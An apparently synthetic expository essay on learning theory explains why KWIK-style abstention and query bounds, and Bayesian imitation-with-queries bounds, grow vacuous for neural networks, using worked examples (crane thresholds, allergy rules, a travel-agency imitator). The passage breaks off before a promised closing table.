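# Why query and abstention bounds become vacuous for neural networks

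## What does a bound on queries promise, and when is it vacuous?

Some learning algorithms abstain, or decline to answer, when the data so far do not settle how to treat a new input. Usually a person then supplies the answer. A query bound is a proven limit on how many times this can happen, however long the algorithm runs. Researchers have proved useful bounds for simple learners, such as those that choose from a short list of rules or fit a linear formula. For neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, the same theorems usually give limits so large that they rule nothing out. Learning theorists call such a bound vacuous. A bound can be vacuous because the proof is crude or because the learning problem really requires that many queries.

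### The protocol

In each round of learning, an input arrives, and the learner either predicts the output or abstains. If it abstains, it receives the true output and updates. The learner does not choose the inputs, and a new input need not resemble any earlier one.

Who or what handles a query or abstention depends on the application. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) mentions a human doctor who supervises AI doctors and a driver who can take over a robotic vehicle. In content moderation, *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) notes that an abstention might instead trigger a cautious default policy.

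An abstention is a refusal to predict and a query is a request for the answer, and some models separate the two. In *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017), the learner incurs a fixed loss each time it abstains and never sees the answer for that round. Yu and Blanchard treat two versions, one that reveals the answer in every round and a "censored" one that reveals it only after a prediction. In most of the theory below, each abstention triggers a query, so one count serves for both.

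### Four rules for a crane

*The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) illustrates the theory with four threshold rules on a line. These could be the rules for a crane whose control program must classify each load, from 1 to 5 tonnes, as safe or unsafe to lift. Rule 1 permits loads up to 1 tonne, rule 2 up to 2 tonnes, and so on to rule 4. These four rules form the program's hypothesis class H, the set of candidate functions. The crane's real limit is 3 tonnes, so rule 3 is correct, but the program doesn't initially have that information. The example therefore satisfies realizability, the assumption that the true function belongs to H.

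| Round | Load (tonnes) | Rules still consistent | Their verdicts | Program's move | Answer received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | all "safe" | predicts "safe" | none |
| 2 | 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | rule 1 "unsafe", others "safe" | abstains | safe |
| 3 | 4 | 2, 3, 4 | rule 4 "safe", others "unsafe" | abstains | unsafe |
| 4 | 2 | 2, 3 | both "safe" | predicts "safe" | none |
| 5 | 3 | 2, 3 | rule 2 "unsafe", rule 3 "safe" | abstains | safe |
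| 6 | 4 | 3 | "unsafe" | predicts "unsafe" | none |

The third column is the version space, the set of rules that agree with every answer so far. The program predicts only when all of these rules make the same prediction. Under realizability, the true rule never leaves the version space, so these predictions are correct. The program doesn't need to see the answer after a prediction, because it would eliminate no rule. The answer after an abstention eliminates at least one, so four rules can cause at most three abstentions, and a finite class H can cause at most |H| − 1.

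If the 3-tonne load had come first, its answer would have removed rules 1 and 2 together, and only one more query would have been needed. But the guarantee has to hold for every order, and Zhang and Chaudhuri show that a hostile environment, which the literature calls an adversary, can force three abstentions from any learner that is not allowed to make mistakes.

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) named this kind of learning KWIK and defined it formally. The learner starts with the class H, a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. The environment picks the true function from H and then picks every input, possibly adversarially. A run fails if any prediction is more than ε from the truth, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The number of abstentions over the run must stay below some bound B(ε, δ).

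The answers in the crane example are exact, so the bound doesn't depend on ε or δ. When answers are noisy, ε and δ can determine most of the bound's size. Learning a biased coin's chance of heads is a problem with only one input, but Li and colleagues' algorithm abstains (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) times. With a tolerance ε of 0.05 and a 1% chance of failure δ, that is about 1,060 abstentions.

In an older model, the learner cannot abstain. It predicts in every round and sees the answer afterwards. A mistake bound is the most errors an adversary can force. If the crane program always follows the majority of its version space, each error removes at least half of the surviving rules, so it errs at most twice. An adversary can force both errors by starting with the 3-tonne load and contradicting whatever the program predicts. The best possible mistake bound for this class, called its Littlestone dimension,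 is therefore two. The Littlestone dimension never exceeds the number of abstentions that KWIK learning requires. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) proves this by making any KWIK algorithm guess wherever it would have abstained, so that each abstention becomes at most one mistake.

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each rule. The prior weight of the truth, w, is the probability it gives the true hypothesis before seeing any data. If the crane program starts with equal probabilities, w is 1/4. If its designer was nearly sure of a 1-tonne limit and put 97% on rule 1 and 1% on each of the others, w is 0.01, even though the class still has only four rules. Bayesian query bounds grow as w shrinks. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposes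 a related "grain of truth" assumption that the learner's prior gives every function at least 1/k of the probability that the correct but unknown prior gives it. When the correct prior puts all its probability on one function, the assumption reduces to w ≥ 1/k.

### Why safety researchers want such bounds

Ordinary training minimizes average error, which can be low even if the model causes a disaster in rare cases. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of an engineering assistant that is generally safe but once suggests an action that causes large-scale harm. *Learning with Catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once, which makes average error the wrong measure for catastrophes.

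Testing can miss rare failures that will appear in deployment, because deployment involves far more queries than any test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a hypothetical chat model for which about one in every 100 million prompts will probably get it to help when it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would miss this flaw about 99% of the time, but a deployment of ten billion prompts would contain about a hundred such prompts.

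The standard guarantees of online learning have the same gap. They limit regret, the shortfall against the best available policy, but ensure only that regret per round shrinks towards zero. If a learner makes 1,000 errors in a million rounds and 10,000 in a hundred million, its error rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01% while the damage keeps accumulating. Plaut and colleagues object to this, and ask that the total chance of catastrophe, not the average per round, go to zero.

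Inputs may also be unlike the training data. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) retells a parable about an army's neural network that seemed to distinguish Soviet from American tanks. In the training photographs, the Soviet tanks stood in sunshine and the American ones under cloud, and the network had learned to detect brightness. A KWIK learner with one hypothesis about tank type and another about brightness would abstain on its first sunny picture of an American tank. The environment may also react to the system. Taylor and colleagues imagine the Soviets disguising their tanks once they learn of the classifier, which would break any guarantee that assumes future data look like past data. A KWIK guarantee doesn't assume this, since it lets an adversary choose the inputs.

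This is why Taylor and colleagues take KWIK as a precedent for the guarantee they want, that after some period a system makes "zero significant mistakes". They consider conformal prediction insufficient where a single error could be very harmful. That method outputs a set of candidate answers that contains the right one about 95% of the time, so over a billion rounds it would miss about 50 million times.

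But the guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. Suppose strong wind makes even a 1-tonne lift unsafe. All four crane rules permit the lift, so the program wrongly predicts "safe" without asking anyone. Realizability has failed because none of the rules is correct, and the program doesn't query because they all agree. The MIRI talk treats this as one of the main problems with KWIK learning, since the actual universe will not be among the hypotheses a learner can represent. The guarantee also depends on the human's answers. Plaut and colleagues allow the mentor to be imperfect, so they measure their agent against the mentor's record rather than against perfect safety.

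### Three yardsticks

Even if a theorem's assumptions all hold and it gives a finite bound, whether that bound is useful depends on what we compare it with.

To be useful, a bound on queries must at least be smaller than the number of rounds, T. A learner that asks in every round makes no mistakes, so a theorem that permits T or more queries adds nothing. Plaut and colleagues require the number of queries to grow more slowly than T, so that the fraction of rounds in which the learner asks falls to zero as T grows. Any constant bound meets this condition, even one of 10^100 queries, which is vacuous in practice because no system will run for that many rounds.

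A second comparison is with the number of questions people can answer over the system's life at a price someone will pay. The third is with the rate of questions a person could tolerate. A driver who has to take over from a self-driving car twice a month is still only supervising it, but at twice a minute the driver is doing the driving.

For example, a service with a bound of 10 million queries might handle a billion inputs a day, which is at the low end of what Jones and colleagues describe. It might have 100 reviewers who each answer one query a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year.

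| Yardstick | What the bound is up against | Verdict on 10 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 365 billion inputs in a year | Useful: under 0.003% of rounds |
| Budget | 12 million answers a year from the reviewers | Useful, though it takes most of a year's work |
| Rate | 100 answers a minute, against about 694,000 inputs a minute | Useless: every query could fall in the first 15 minutes |

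The results of these tests depend on the deployment. With ten reviewers, the same bound also fails the budget test. It fails even the first test for a hospital system that reads 50 scans a day for ten years, or about 180,000 rounds.

A query bound limits the total number of abstentions but not their rate in any particular week, so a slow launch does not reliably fix the third failure. In a slow launch, the operator feeds the service only as many inputs as the reviewers could answer if it abstained on all of them. At 100 a minute, 10 million inputs take about 208 working days, which is tolerable. But a trial period with few abstentions does not show that the abstentions are over, because the crane program could lift 1-tonne loads for years before the first 4-tonne load arrived.

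### A loose proof or a hard problem

When a bound fails all three tests, the next step is to determine whether the problem is hard or the bound is loose. A query bound is an upper bound, which guarantees that some algorithm never abstains more than B times. A better algorithm, or a better analysis of the same one, might show that far fewer abstentions are enough. A lower bound shows that an adversary can make every algorithm that obeys the rules abstain at least L times. If L is close to B, the problem is hard and no proof could lower the bound by much, but if the number of abstentions actually required is far below B, the bound is loose.

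Li and colleagues left open whether some "dimension" of a class would yield KWIK bounds. Zhang and Chaudhuri later supplied one for yes-or-no predictions. They represent the adversary's strategy as a tree of inputs and answers, and show that a number computed from the tree equals the number of abstentions the best deterministic algorithm needs in the worst case. When no mistakes are allowed, this number is the KWIK dimension. It is three for the four crane rules, so the bound |H| − 1 is exact there.

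Counting hypotheses gives a vacuous bound for linear functions, which multiply each of d variables by a fixed coefficient and add up the results. There are infinitely many such functions, so the bound |H| − 1 is infinite, but only because the number of hypotheses is a crude measure of the class. Without noise, d abstentions are enough. Li and colleagues show why with a small route-planning problem. Once the learner has seen that the input (1, 1, 1) has output 3 and (1, 0, 0) has output 1, it can work out that (0, 1, 1) has output 2, because that input is the difference of the other two. The learner needs to query only when an input is not a linear combination of earlier ones, which can happen at most d times. An adversary can present d such inputs, so d is also a lower bound.

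Some classes have a large bound that no better algorithm or proof can lower. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, gives an example in which each input is a string of n binary digits and exactly one of the possible inputs is positive, like the one combination that opens a lock. The class has 2ⁿ members, one for each input that could be positive. While every answer has been negative, any new input might be the positive one, so a learner that must never err has to keep asking. In the worst case it asks 2ⁿ − 1 times, which is 1,073,741,823 queries for n = 30.

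Even this lower bound of a billion queries holds only when the learner must make no mistakes and the inputs are worst-case. A learner that is allowed one mistake can answer "negative" every time until it is wrong, and it never needs to abstain. Relaxing either condition gives a different problem with its own bounds.

Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2016 that efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and low-dimensional linear functions. They suggested extending the framework to neural networks, expected this to require different statistical assumptions, and left open which guarantees would still hold. A huge upper bound for a network doesn't settle that question, because the bound may be far larger than the number of queries needed. Counting hypotheses also gave an infinite bound for linear functions in d dimensions, which turned out to need only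 d queries.

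## How does the number of abstentions grow with the size of the class?

A learner that must never be wrong may have to abstain |H| − 1 times, where |H| is the number of hypotheses in the class, while one that always predicts can limit its mistakes to log₂|H|. For a class of about a million hypotheses, that means up to about a million abstentions, compared with at most about 20 mistakes. For a large neural network, log₂|H| itself is in the billions.

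### Proofs of the two bounds

Suppose a clinic wants a program that predicts whether a meal will cause an allergic reaction in a particular patient. The kitchen uses 20 ingredients, the patient could be allergic to any combination of them, and a meal causes a reaction if it contains at least one allergen. Each hypothesis is one possible set of allergens, so |H| is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. When the program abstains, an allergist tests the meal and reports the result.

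If the program has to predict for every meal and sees the outcome afterwards, it can predict what the majority of its version space predicts. As in the crane example, each mistake removes at least half of the hypotheses, so at most |H|/2^m remain after m mistakes. The true hypothesis is always among them, so |H|/2^m is at least 1 and m is at most log₂|H|. For this patient the limit is 20 mistakes. The same argument works for more than two possible outputs if the program picks the one that the most hypotheses predict. If that output is wrong, the hypotheses that predicted the correct one cannot outnumber those that predicted the program's choice, so at most half survive.

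If the program must never be wrong, it predicts only when the whole version space agrees, as the crane program did. Each abstention then eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the program can abstain at most |H| − 1 times, or 1,048,575 here. This bound is much larger than the bound on mistakes because an abstention may remove only one hypothesis from the version space, while a mistake always halves it.

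Li and colleagues give another limit that does not depend on the hypotheses. A learner can memorize every answer and abstain only on inputs it has not seen, so it never needs more abstentions than there are possible inputs. Either limit can be the smaller one. In their example, a bar owner wants to predict fights. One patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain other patron is there to keep the peace. With 20 patrons there are over a million possible guest lists to memorize, but only 380 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker, so 379 abstentions are enough.

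### Classes that need exponentially many abstentions

In the lock example from the previous section, exactly one of the 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits is positive. This example reaches the bound of |H| − 1 because each "negative" answer rules out only one string.

Majority vote makes far fewer mistakes on this class than its bound allows, because its first mistake identifies the positive string. The Littlestone dimension is therefore 1 for every n, while the KWIK dimension is 2ⁿ − 1, so a small mistake bound does not imply any limit on abstentions.

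Sayedi and colleagues show that the bound |H| − 1 is tight if every group of two or more hypotheses has an input on which exactly one member disagrees with all the others. An adversary can then keep presenting such inputs and give the majority's answer each time, so the learner eliminates only one hypothesis per abstention. Threshold rules like the crane's satisfy this condition, so a thousand possible weight limits can force 999 abstentions.

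The same problem that affects locks and thresholds arises in the allergy example, where there are 184,756 meals with exactly ten ingredients. For each of these meals, there is a possible patient who is allergic to exactly the other ten ingredients, and who could therefore eat that meal safely but would react to every other ten-ingredient meal. Suppose the real patient is allergic to everything, and the kitchen serves these meals one after another. The allergist reports a reaction each time, but the program still can't rule out that the next meal is safe, so if it must never be wrong, it abstains on all 184,756 meals.

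A program that is allowed to make mistakes can predict a reaction whenever the meal contains an ingredient it has not yet cleared. Every mistake clears at least one ingredient, so it makes at most 20 mistakes. Logicians call these allergy rules ("reaction if peanut or egg or...") monotone disjunctions. Li and colleagues report the same gap for conjunctions, rules that require several conditions to hold at once. With n conditions, a learner that guesses can learn the rule with at most n + 1 mistakes, but one that never errs may need to abstain on the order of 2^(n/2) times.

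### What a few mistakes buy

Sayedi and colleagues asked how far the number of abstentions falls if the learner may make up to k mistakes. With one mistake allowed, the program in the allergy example takes a vote on each meal and compares the size of the minority with a cut-off of 1,024, the square root of |H|.

- If the minority has fewer than 1,024 members, the program predicts with the majority. If it turns out to be wrong, only the minority survives. It has then used its one mistake, and it finishes under the unanimity rule with at most 1,023 hypotheses left.
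- If the minority has 1,024 members or more, the program abstains. Whichever side is wrong, at least 1,024 hypotheses drop out, so this can happen at most 1,024 times.

The total is at most 2,048 abstentions, down from more than a million. For larger k, the program starts with the cut-off |H|^(k/(k+1)) and lowers it after each mistake. The k mistakes divide the run into k + 1 stages. The program abstains at most |H|^(1/(k+1)) times in each stage, which gives the general bound of (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)).

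The table below gives the numbers for a class of 2²⁰ hypotheses. The last column uses a sharper formula from Zhang and Chaudhuri, which limits mistakes and abstentions together.

| Mistakes allowed (k) | Abstentions, at most | Mistakes plus abstentions, at most (sharper formula) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 | 2,048 | 1,447 |
| 3 | 128 | 71 |
| 9 | 40 | 21 |
| 19 | 40 | 20 |

With 20 mistakes allowed, majority vote needs no abstentions. Allowing the first few mistakes accounts for most of the reduction in abstentions, and allowing nineteen instead of nine barely reduces them further.

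Sayedi and colleagues relate this to an old puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, you have to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time, because a broken egg ends the search. With two eggs, you can skip floors until the first one breaks, then go up one floor at a time from the last safe floor. For 100 floors, that takes about 14 drops. A learner allowed k mistakes is like someone with k + 1 eggs.

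The trade-off has two drawbacks that the table leaves out. An adversary chooses the inputs, so the one permitted mistake could be on the meal that kills the patient. The learner also needs to see the outcome after it predicts, as Balsubramani points out. Under the original KWIK rules, it sees outcomes only when it abstains, which does no harm because its predictions are never wrong. But once mistakes are allowed, a program that labels every string "negative" will go on doing so forever if nobody reports the one string it got wrong.

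For some classes, a simple procedure replaces the vote over a million hypotheses. In the allergy example, Sayedi and colleagues' method sorts ingredients into harmful, harmless and unknown. If a meal has no harmful ingredient and exactly one unknown one, the program abstains, and the answer shows whether that ingredient is harmful. If the meal has no harmful ingredient and two or more unknown ones, the program predicts a reaction, and a mistake shows that all of them are harmless. Each mistake removes at least two ingredients from the unknown list, so if the program makes M mistakes, it abstains at most 20 − 2M times. It makes at most ten mistakes, and its mistakes and abstentions together never exceed 20.

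### The exact optimum

The bounds so far depend only on the number of hypotheses. For a given class, Zhang and Chaudhuri's extended Littlestone dimension equals the smallest total of mistakes and abstentions that a deterministic learner can guarantee if it may make at most k mistakes.

For a finite class, one can compute it by working backwards from version spaces with a single hypothesis, where the total is 0. Let E(V, k) be the optimum for a version space V with k mistakes left. For an input x, let V₊ be the hypotheses that survive if the answer is positive and V₋ those that survive if it is negative. With k ≥ 1, the recurrence is equivalent to

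E(V, k) = 1 + max over x of min{ E(V₊, k − 1), E(V₋, k − 1), max(E(V₊, k), E(V₋, k)) },

where x ranges over the inputs on which V disagrees. The adversary picks x to make the total as large as possible, and the learner picks the option that keeps it smallest. The first term is what follows if the learner predicts "negative" and is wrong, the second if it predicts "positive" and is wrong, and the third if it abstains. With k = 0 the learner can't risk a prediction, so only the third term remains. E(H, 0) is the KWIK dimension.

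The four crane rules show how the adversary's best plan depends on k. With no mistakes allowed, it can start with the 2-tonne load and answer "safe". This eliminates only rule 1, and the adversary can eliminate one rule at a time twice more, for a total of three abstentions. If the learner may make one mistake, the adversary does better to start with the 3-tonne load. With the 2-tonne load, the learner would predict "safe", and if that were wrong, only rule 1 would be left. The 3-tonne load splits the rules two against two, so whatever the learner does, the adversary can keep two rules in play and force one more mistake or abstention. The optimum is therefore two.

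Zhang and Chaudhuri also prove that for any finite class the optimum is at most the largest t for which

C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + ... + C(t, k + 1) ≤ |H|,

where C(t, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from t. This formula produced the last column of the table. For threshold rules it is exact, so no better proof could lower those figures for every class of that size.

The definition extends to infinite classes, where allowing one more mistake can take the number of abstentions from unlimited to zero. Suppose a learner classifies an endless supply of substances, at most five of which are unsafe. If it is allowed five mistakes, it can call everything safe and never abstain, because it will be wrong at most five times. If it is allowed only four, an adversary can force any number of abstentions.

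### Noisy answers

The proof of the |H| − 1 bound relies on each answer being correct and final. A single noisy answer can't eliminate a hypothesis. Suppose two weather models give different chances of rain, one of them is right, and the learner must either state the chance to within 0.05 or abstain. Each abstention reveals only whether it rained that day. Li and colleagues' method compares the models' squared errors on the days when they clearly disagree. For a 1% chance of failure, their formula allows about 18,000 abstentions before the learner can discard one of the models.

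For K hypotheses, a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, the bound on the number of abstentions is of order (K/ε²) log(K/δ). Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, obtain it with a Bayesian learner that starts with equal probability on all K hypotheses, updates these probabilities as data arrive, and predicts with the weighted average. The learner abstains whenever its calculated limit on the error of that average exceeds ε. With K = 2²⁰, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 7.7 billion, before any constant factor.

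The factor K arises for the same reason as the |H| − 1 bound. Lattimore and colleagues note that the worst case occurs only when, in each round, a single hypothesis differs from the average. The learner then has to discredit the hypotheses one at a time, and it needs many noisy answers to discredit each one.

Yet the same learner's predictions become accurate quickly. Over infinitely many rounds, its expected total prediction error, measured by a standard distance between probability distributions, is at most ln K, which is about 14 for a million hypotheses. The learner can't use this to decide when to predict, because computing the error in a given round requires the true probabilities. It has to rely on an upper bound on the error that it can calculate from the data, and in the worst case the sum of these bounds grows like K log K. The learner may therefore keep abstaining long after its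 predictions have become accurate.

The dependence on class size is mild again if mistakes and abstentions are both allowed and each simply adds to a total loss. Cortes and colleagues compare a learner with the best of K experts, each of which has its own rule for when to abstain. A mistake adds 1 to the loss and an abstention adds c. Over T rounds, the learner's loss exceeds the best expert's by at most √(2(c² + 1)T ln K), which is about 5,300 for a million experts, a million rounds and c = 0.1. But this guarantee limits only the total loss, so the learner can still make thousands of mistakes.

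### Large classes that need few abstentions

A huge class can require relatively few abstentions. Suppose a port has ten cranes, and each crane's weight limit has 1,000 possible values. There are 10³⁰ possible combinations of limits, so the bound |H| − 1 is useless. But the port can run a separate learner for each crane. Each learner abstains at most 999 times, so together they abstain at most 9,990 times. Li and colleagues prove that abstentions add in this way for any problem that splits into separate groups of inputs, even though the numbers of hypotheses multiply.

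Linear functions are another benign case. There are infinitely many of them, but as the previous section showed, a learner in d dimensions needs at most d abstentions when there is no noise, because each answer is an exact number that fixes the function along a new direction.

If the answers contain random noise, Li and colleagues' bound grows from d to the order of d³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. For ten variables and a tolerance of 0.05, the bound rises from 10 abstentions to about 160 million. Balsubramani cites a bound of order d/ε², or about 4,000 abstentions in this example, but it holds only if the adversary fixes all its inputs in advance.

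The learner also needs many abstentions if it sees only the sign of the linear function. It then has to learn the boundary between positive and negative inputs, which is what a single artificial neuron with a yes-or-no output computes. Sayedi and colleagues assume that every input, scaled to length one, lies at least a distance γ from the boundary. With k mistakes allowed, their algorithm needs on the order of R^(1/k) log R abstentions, where R = (1 + √d/γ)^d. For ten variables (d = 10) and γ = 0.1, this is about 1,100 abstentions with ten mistakes, 37,000 with five, and 5 × 10¹⁶ with one. Balsubramani observes that the number of permitted mistakes has to grow in proportion to d to keep the bound manageable.

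### Counting a network's functions

A neural network's hypothesis class H contains every function that some setting of its weights produces. If a computer stores each weight in 16 bits, N weights have 2^(16N) possible settings. Different settings may produce the same function, so |H| is at most 2^(16N).

| Number of weights | Mistake bound | Abstention bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 65,535 |
| 2 | 32 | 4.3 billion |
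| 100 | 1,600 | about 4 × 10⁴⁸¹ |
| 1 billion | 16 billion | a number with 4.8 billion digits |

The hundred reviewers in the previous section could answer 12 million queries a year, so the abstention bound exceeds any reasonable budget once the network has two weights. Storing weights more coarsely doesn't help much, because a billion weights at 4 bits each still have 2^(4 billion) settings. The number of settings is finite only because the weights are rounded. Zhang and Chaudhuri note that if a threshold can lie anywhere on a line, the Littlestone dimension is infinite, and one neuron with real-valued weights can represent all such thresholds.

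The 16 billion mistakes may be tolerable for a language model that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Over ten trillion tokens, they would be 0.16% of predictions, and the text itself supplies every correct answer. Real text is not deterministic, so Lattimore and colleagues' result fits better. If one of the network's functions gives the true probabilities and the learner starts with equal weight on every function, the learner's expected total error is at most 11 billion, or about 0.001 per token.

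The hundred reviewers would need more than 1,300 years to supply 16 billion human answers. The mistake bound is also for majority vote, an algorithm that nobody can run because it has to poll every surviving function. Balsubramani notes that just storing the version space can take exponential memory. Ordinary training doesn't poll the surviving functions, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

The abstention bound remains vacuous even when the learner is allowed some mistakes. With a million mistakes allowed, Sayedi and colleagues' formula still gives about 10^4,822 abstentions for the billion-weight network. The formula falls to tens of billions only if the learner is allowed billions of mistakes.

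For a language model, the abstention bound is loose, because a learner can memorize answers and never has to abstain twice on the same prompt. If prompts are 1,000 tokens long and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible prompts, far fewer than the functions in the table. But this smaller bound is also vacuous, because no system will ever see more than a tiny fraction of those prompts. A useful bound would require a proof that the network's functions have some structure that makes each answer informative, as the separate cranes and the noiseless linear functions do, and we can't tell from the number of weights whether they have it.

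## Why do Bayesian query bounds depend so badly on the prior weight of the truth?

A Bayesian learner can consider a huge class of hypotheses and still give the true one a reasonable share of its initial probability. A bound that depends on this share, the prior weight w, could therefore be small even when |H| − 1 is very large. However, the known query bounds grow quickly as w shrinks. The total error of a learner that predicts in every round grows only with log(1/w), but a learner that must also recognize when it might be wrong can need about 1/w queries. One prominent guarantee, for learners that imitate a person, grows with 1/w⁴.

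### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) studies a program, the imitator, that learns to act as a particular person, the demonstrator, would. Earlier theory assumed that the environment restarts, as if a driving program got a new car after every crash. This imitator gets no restarts. It acts from the first round, without a separate training phase, and can hand the decision to the demonstrator in any round.

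In the paper's example, the demonstrator works for a travel agency and chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. For each request, she answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Her answers vary because the clients like variety, but for each client and question the probability of "yes" is fixed at 1/3, 2/3 or 1. These 12 unknown probabilities give 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of the demonstrator.

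In each round, the imitator does the following:

1. It updates its posterior, the probability of each model given the data. It multiplies each model's prior weight by the probabilities that the model gave to the demonstrator's past choices, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Its own choices don't count, because they are no evidence about the demonstrator.
2. It ranks the models by posterior weight and selects a top set. A model belongs to this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. The designer chooses the threshold α.
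3. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives to that action.
4. It takes each action with this lowest probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability it queries the demonstrator, who then chooses the action.

Suppose only three models of one client's taste for Michelin stars remain, and α is 0.2.

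| Model | Posterior weight | Weight needed | In the top set? | Chance of "yes" | Chance of "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.12 | yes | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.18 | yes | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.20 | no | 1 | 0 |
| Lowest in the top set | | | | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The imitator answers "yes" with probability 1/3, answers "no" with probability 1/3, and queries with the remaining 1/3. If α were 0.05, model C would join the top set. The lowest probability of "no" would then be zero, and the query probability would rise to 2/3.

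As long as the true model is in the top set, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action by itself than the demonstrator is. If a client always wants a Michelin star, the true model gives "no" a probability of zero, so the imitator never chooses "no".

### The two theorems

Theorem 2 in the paper shows that the true model stays in the top set in every round with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true model's prior weight. The proof tracks the inverse of the true model's posterior weight, which starts at 1/w and never rises on average. A gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games has at most a 1% chance of ever holding $100. By the same reasoning, the inverse weight has at most an α/w chance of ever reaching 1/α, and the true model can't leave the top set before then.

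So α has to be smaller than w, or the theorem guarantees nothing. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude lower. To do this, the designer has to estimate w, because a designer who knew the true model would not need an imitator. The paper has no general method for estimating w.

Theorem 1 limits querying. If θₜ is the probability of a query in round t and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

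expected value of (θ₁³ + θ₂³ + θ₃³ + ...) ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

Lowering α reduces the chance of losing the truth in one theorem but raises the query bound in the other. To keep that chance below δ, the designer sets α = δw, where w is the prior weight of the truth, and the bound becomes roughly 24|A|/(δ³w⁴). Cohen and colleagues call this "effectively quartic" in 1/w, so halving w makes the bound 16 times larger. With two actions, a prior weight of 1/1,000 and a δ of 1%, the bound is about 5 × 10¹⁹.

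### What a bound on cubes limits

Each round adds the cube of the imitator's query probability to the sum, so a certain query adds 1 and a 10% chance of a query adds only 0.001. If the expected sum is at most S, the expected number of rounds with a query probability of at least 1/2 is at most 8S, and the expected number with a probability of at least 10% is at most 1,000S.

The query probability must therefore fall towards zero, but the total number of queries can still be infinite. If the probability in round t is 1/√t, the cubes of these probabilities add up to about 2.6 over an infinite run, yet the imitator makes about 2,000 queries in the first million rounds and 20,000 in the first hundred million. A KWIK bound, by contrast, limits the total number of abstentions.

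A step in the paper's proofs converts the bound on cubes into a limit of T^(2/3) × S^(1/3) on the expected number of queries in a run of T rounds. This limit is smaller than T only when T is larger than S. Until the run has lasted S rounds, the guarantee is therefore no better than the trivial limit of one query per round. If S is 5 × 10¹⁹, a service with a billion inputs a day would take more than 130 million years to reach that point.

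### Errors of order log(1/w) and of order 1/w

A full Bayesian learner predicts with the weighted average of all its models. The true model has prior weight w in this average, so the average gives any sequence of outcomes at least w times the probability that the true model gives it. If the true model is deterministic, the learner's probabilities for the correct answers multiply to at least w over the entire run. Each time the learner gives the correct answer a probability of 1/2 or less, this product at least halves. That can happen at most log₂(1/w) times, or about 20 times if w is one in a million.

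Lattimore and colleagues state that when the truth may be random, the previous section's limit of ln K on total error becomes ln(1/w) for an arbitrary prior, where w is the prior weight of the truth.

A learner that acts on its most probable model has no such protection. At most 1/w models can start with at least as much weight as the truth, but if each error discredits only one of them, the learner may make almost 1/w errors.

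Michael Cohen announced the imitation result on the AI Alignment Forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021). In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a hard case in which a learner has N hypotheses about a deterministic person, only one of them correct, and faces N potentially catastrophic decisions. On one of these decisions, all N − 1 incorrect hypotheses make the same catastrophic prediction, and the learner doesn't know in advance which decision it is.

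The lock example from the previous section has this form. Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses with equal prior weight, and hypothesis k disagrees with all the others on decision k and nowhere else. If hypothesis 700 is correct, every other hypothesis is wrong on decision 700. Three kinds of learner fare very differently:

| Learner | Result if hypothesis 700 is correct |
|---|---|
| Predicts with the full Bayesian average | Nearly right on 699 decisions, then gives the catastrophic answer a probability above 99% |
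| Follows the most probable hypothesis, and the lowest-numbered one in a tie | Wrong on the first 699 decisions, correct afterwards |
| Queries unless all surviving hypotheses agree | Never wrong, but queries 700 times |

The full Bayesian learner's total error, measured by the logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct answer, is exactly ln 1,000, or about 6.9, of which 5.7 comes from decision 700. The logarithmic bound holds, but it allows the one mistake the learner had to avoid. It limits how many serious errors occur but doesn't show when they will occur.

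In the worst case, when hypothesis 1,000 is correct, the third learner queries 999 times, which is 1/w − 1. Cohen and colleagues' imitator does the same if α is small enough to keep all the surviving hypotheses in its top set. The lowest probability that the hypotheses in this set assign to each action is then zero, so the imitator queries with certainty.

For a general prior, the error limits that Lattimore and colleagues' learner calculates also add up to order 1/w times the sum of the prior's entropy and some logarithmic terms, where w is the prior weight of the truth. Their method requires a value for w, and they note that a cautiously low estimate makes the bound larger.

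The next table shows how the three rates diverge. The last column assumes two actions and a 1% chance of losing the truth.

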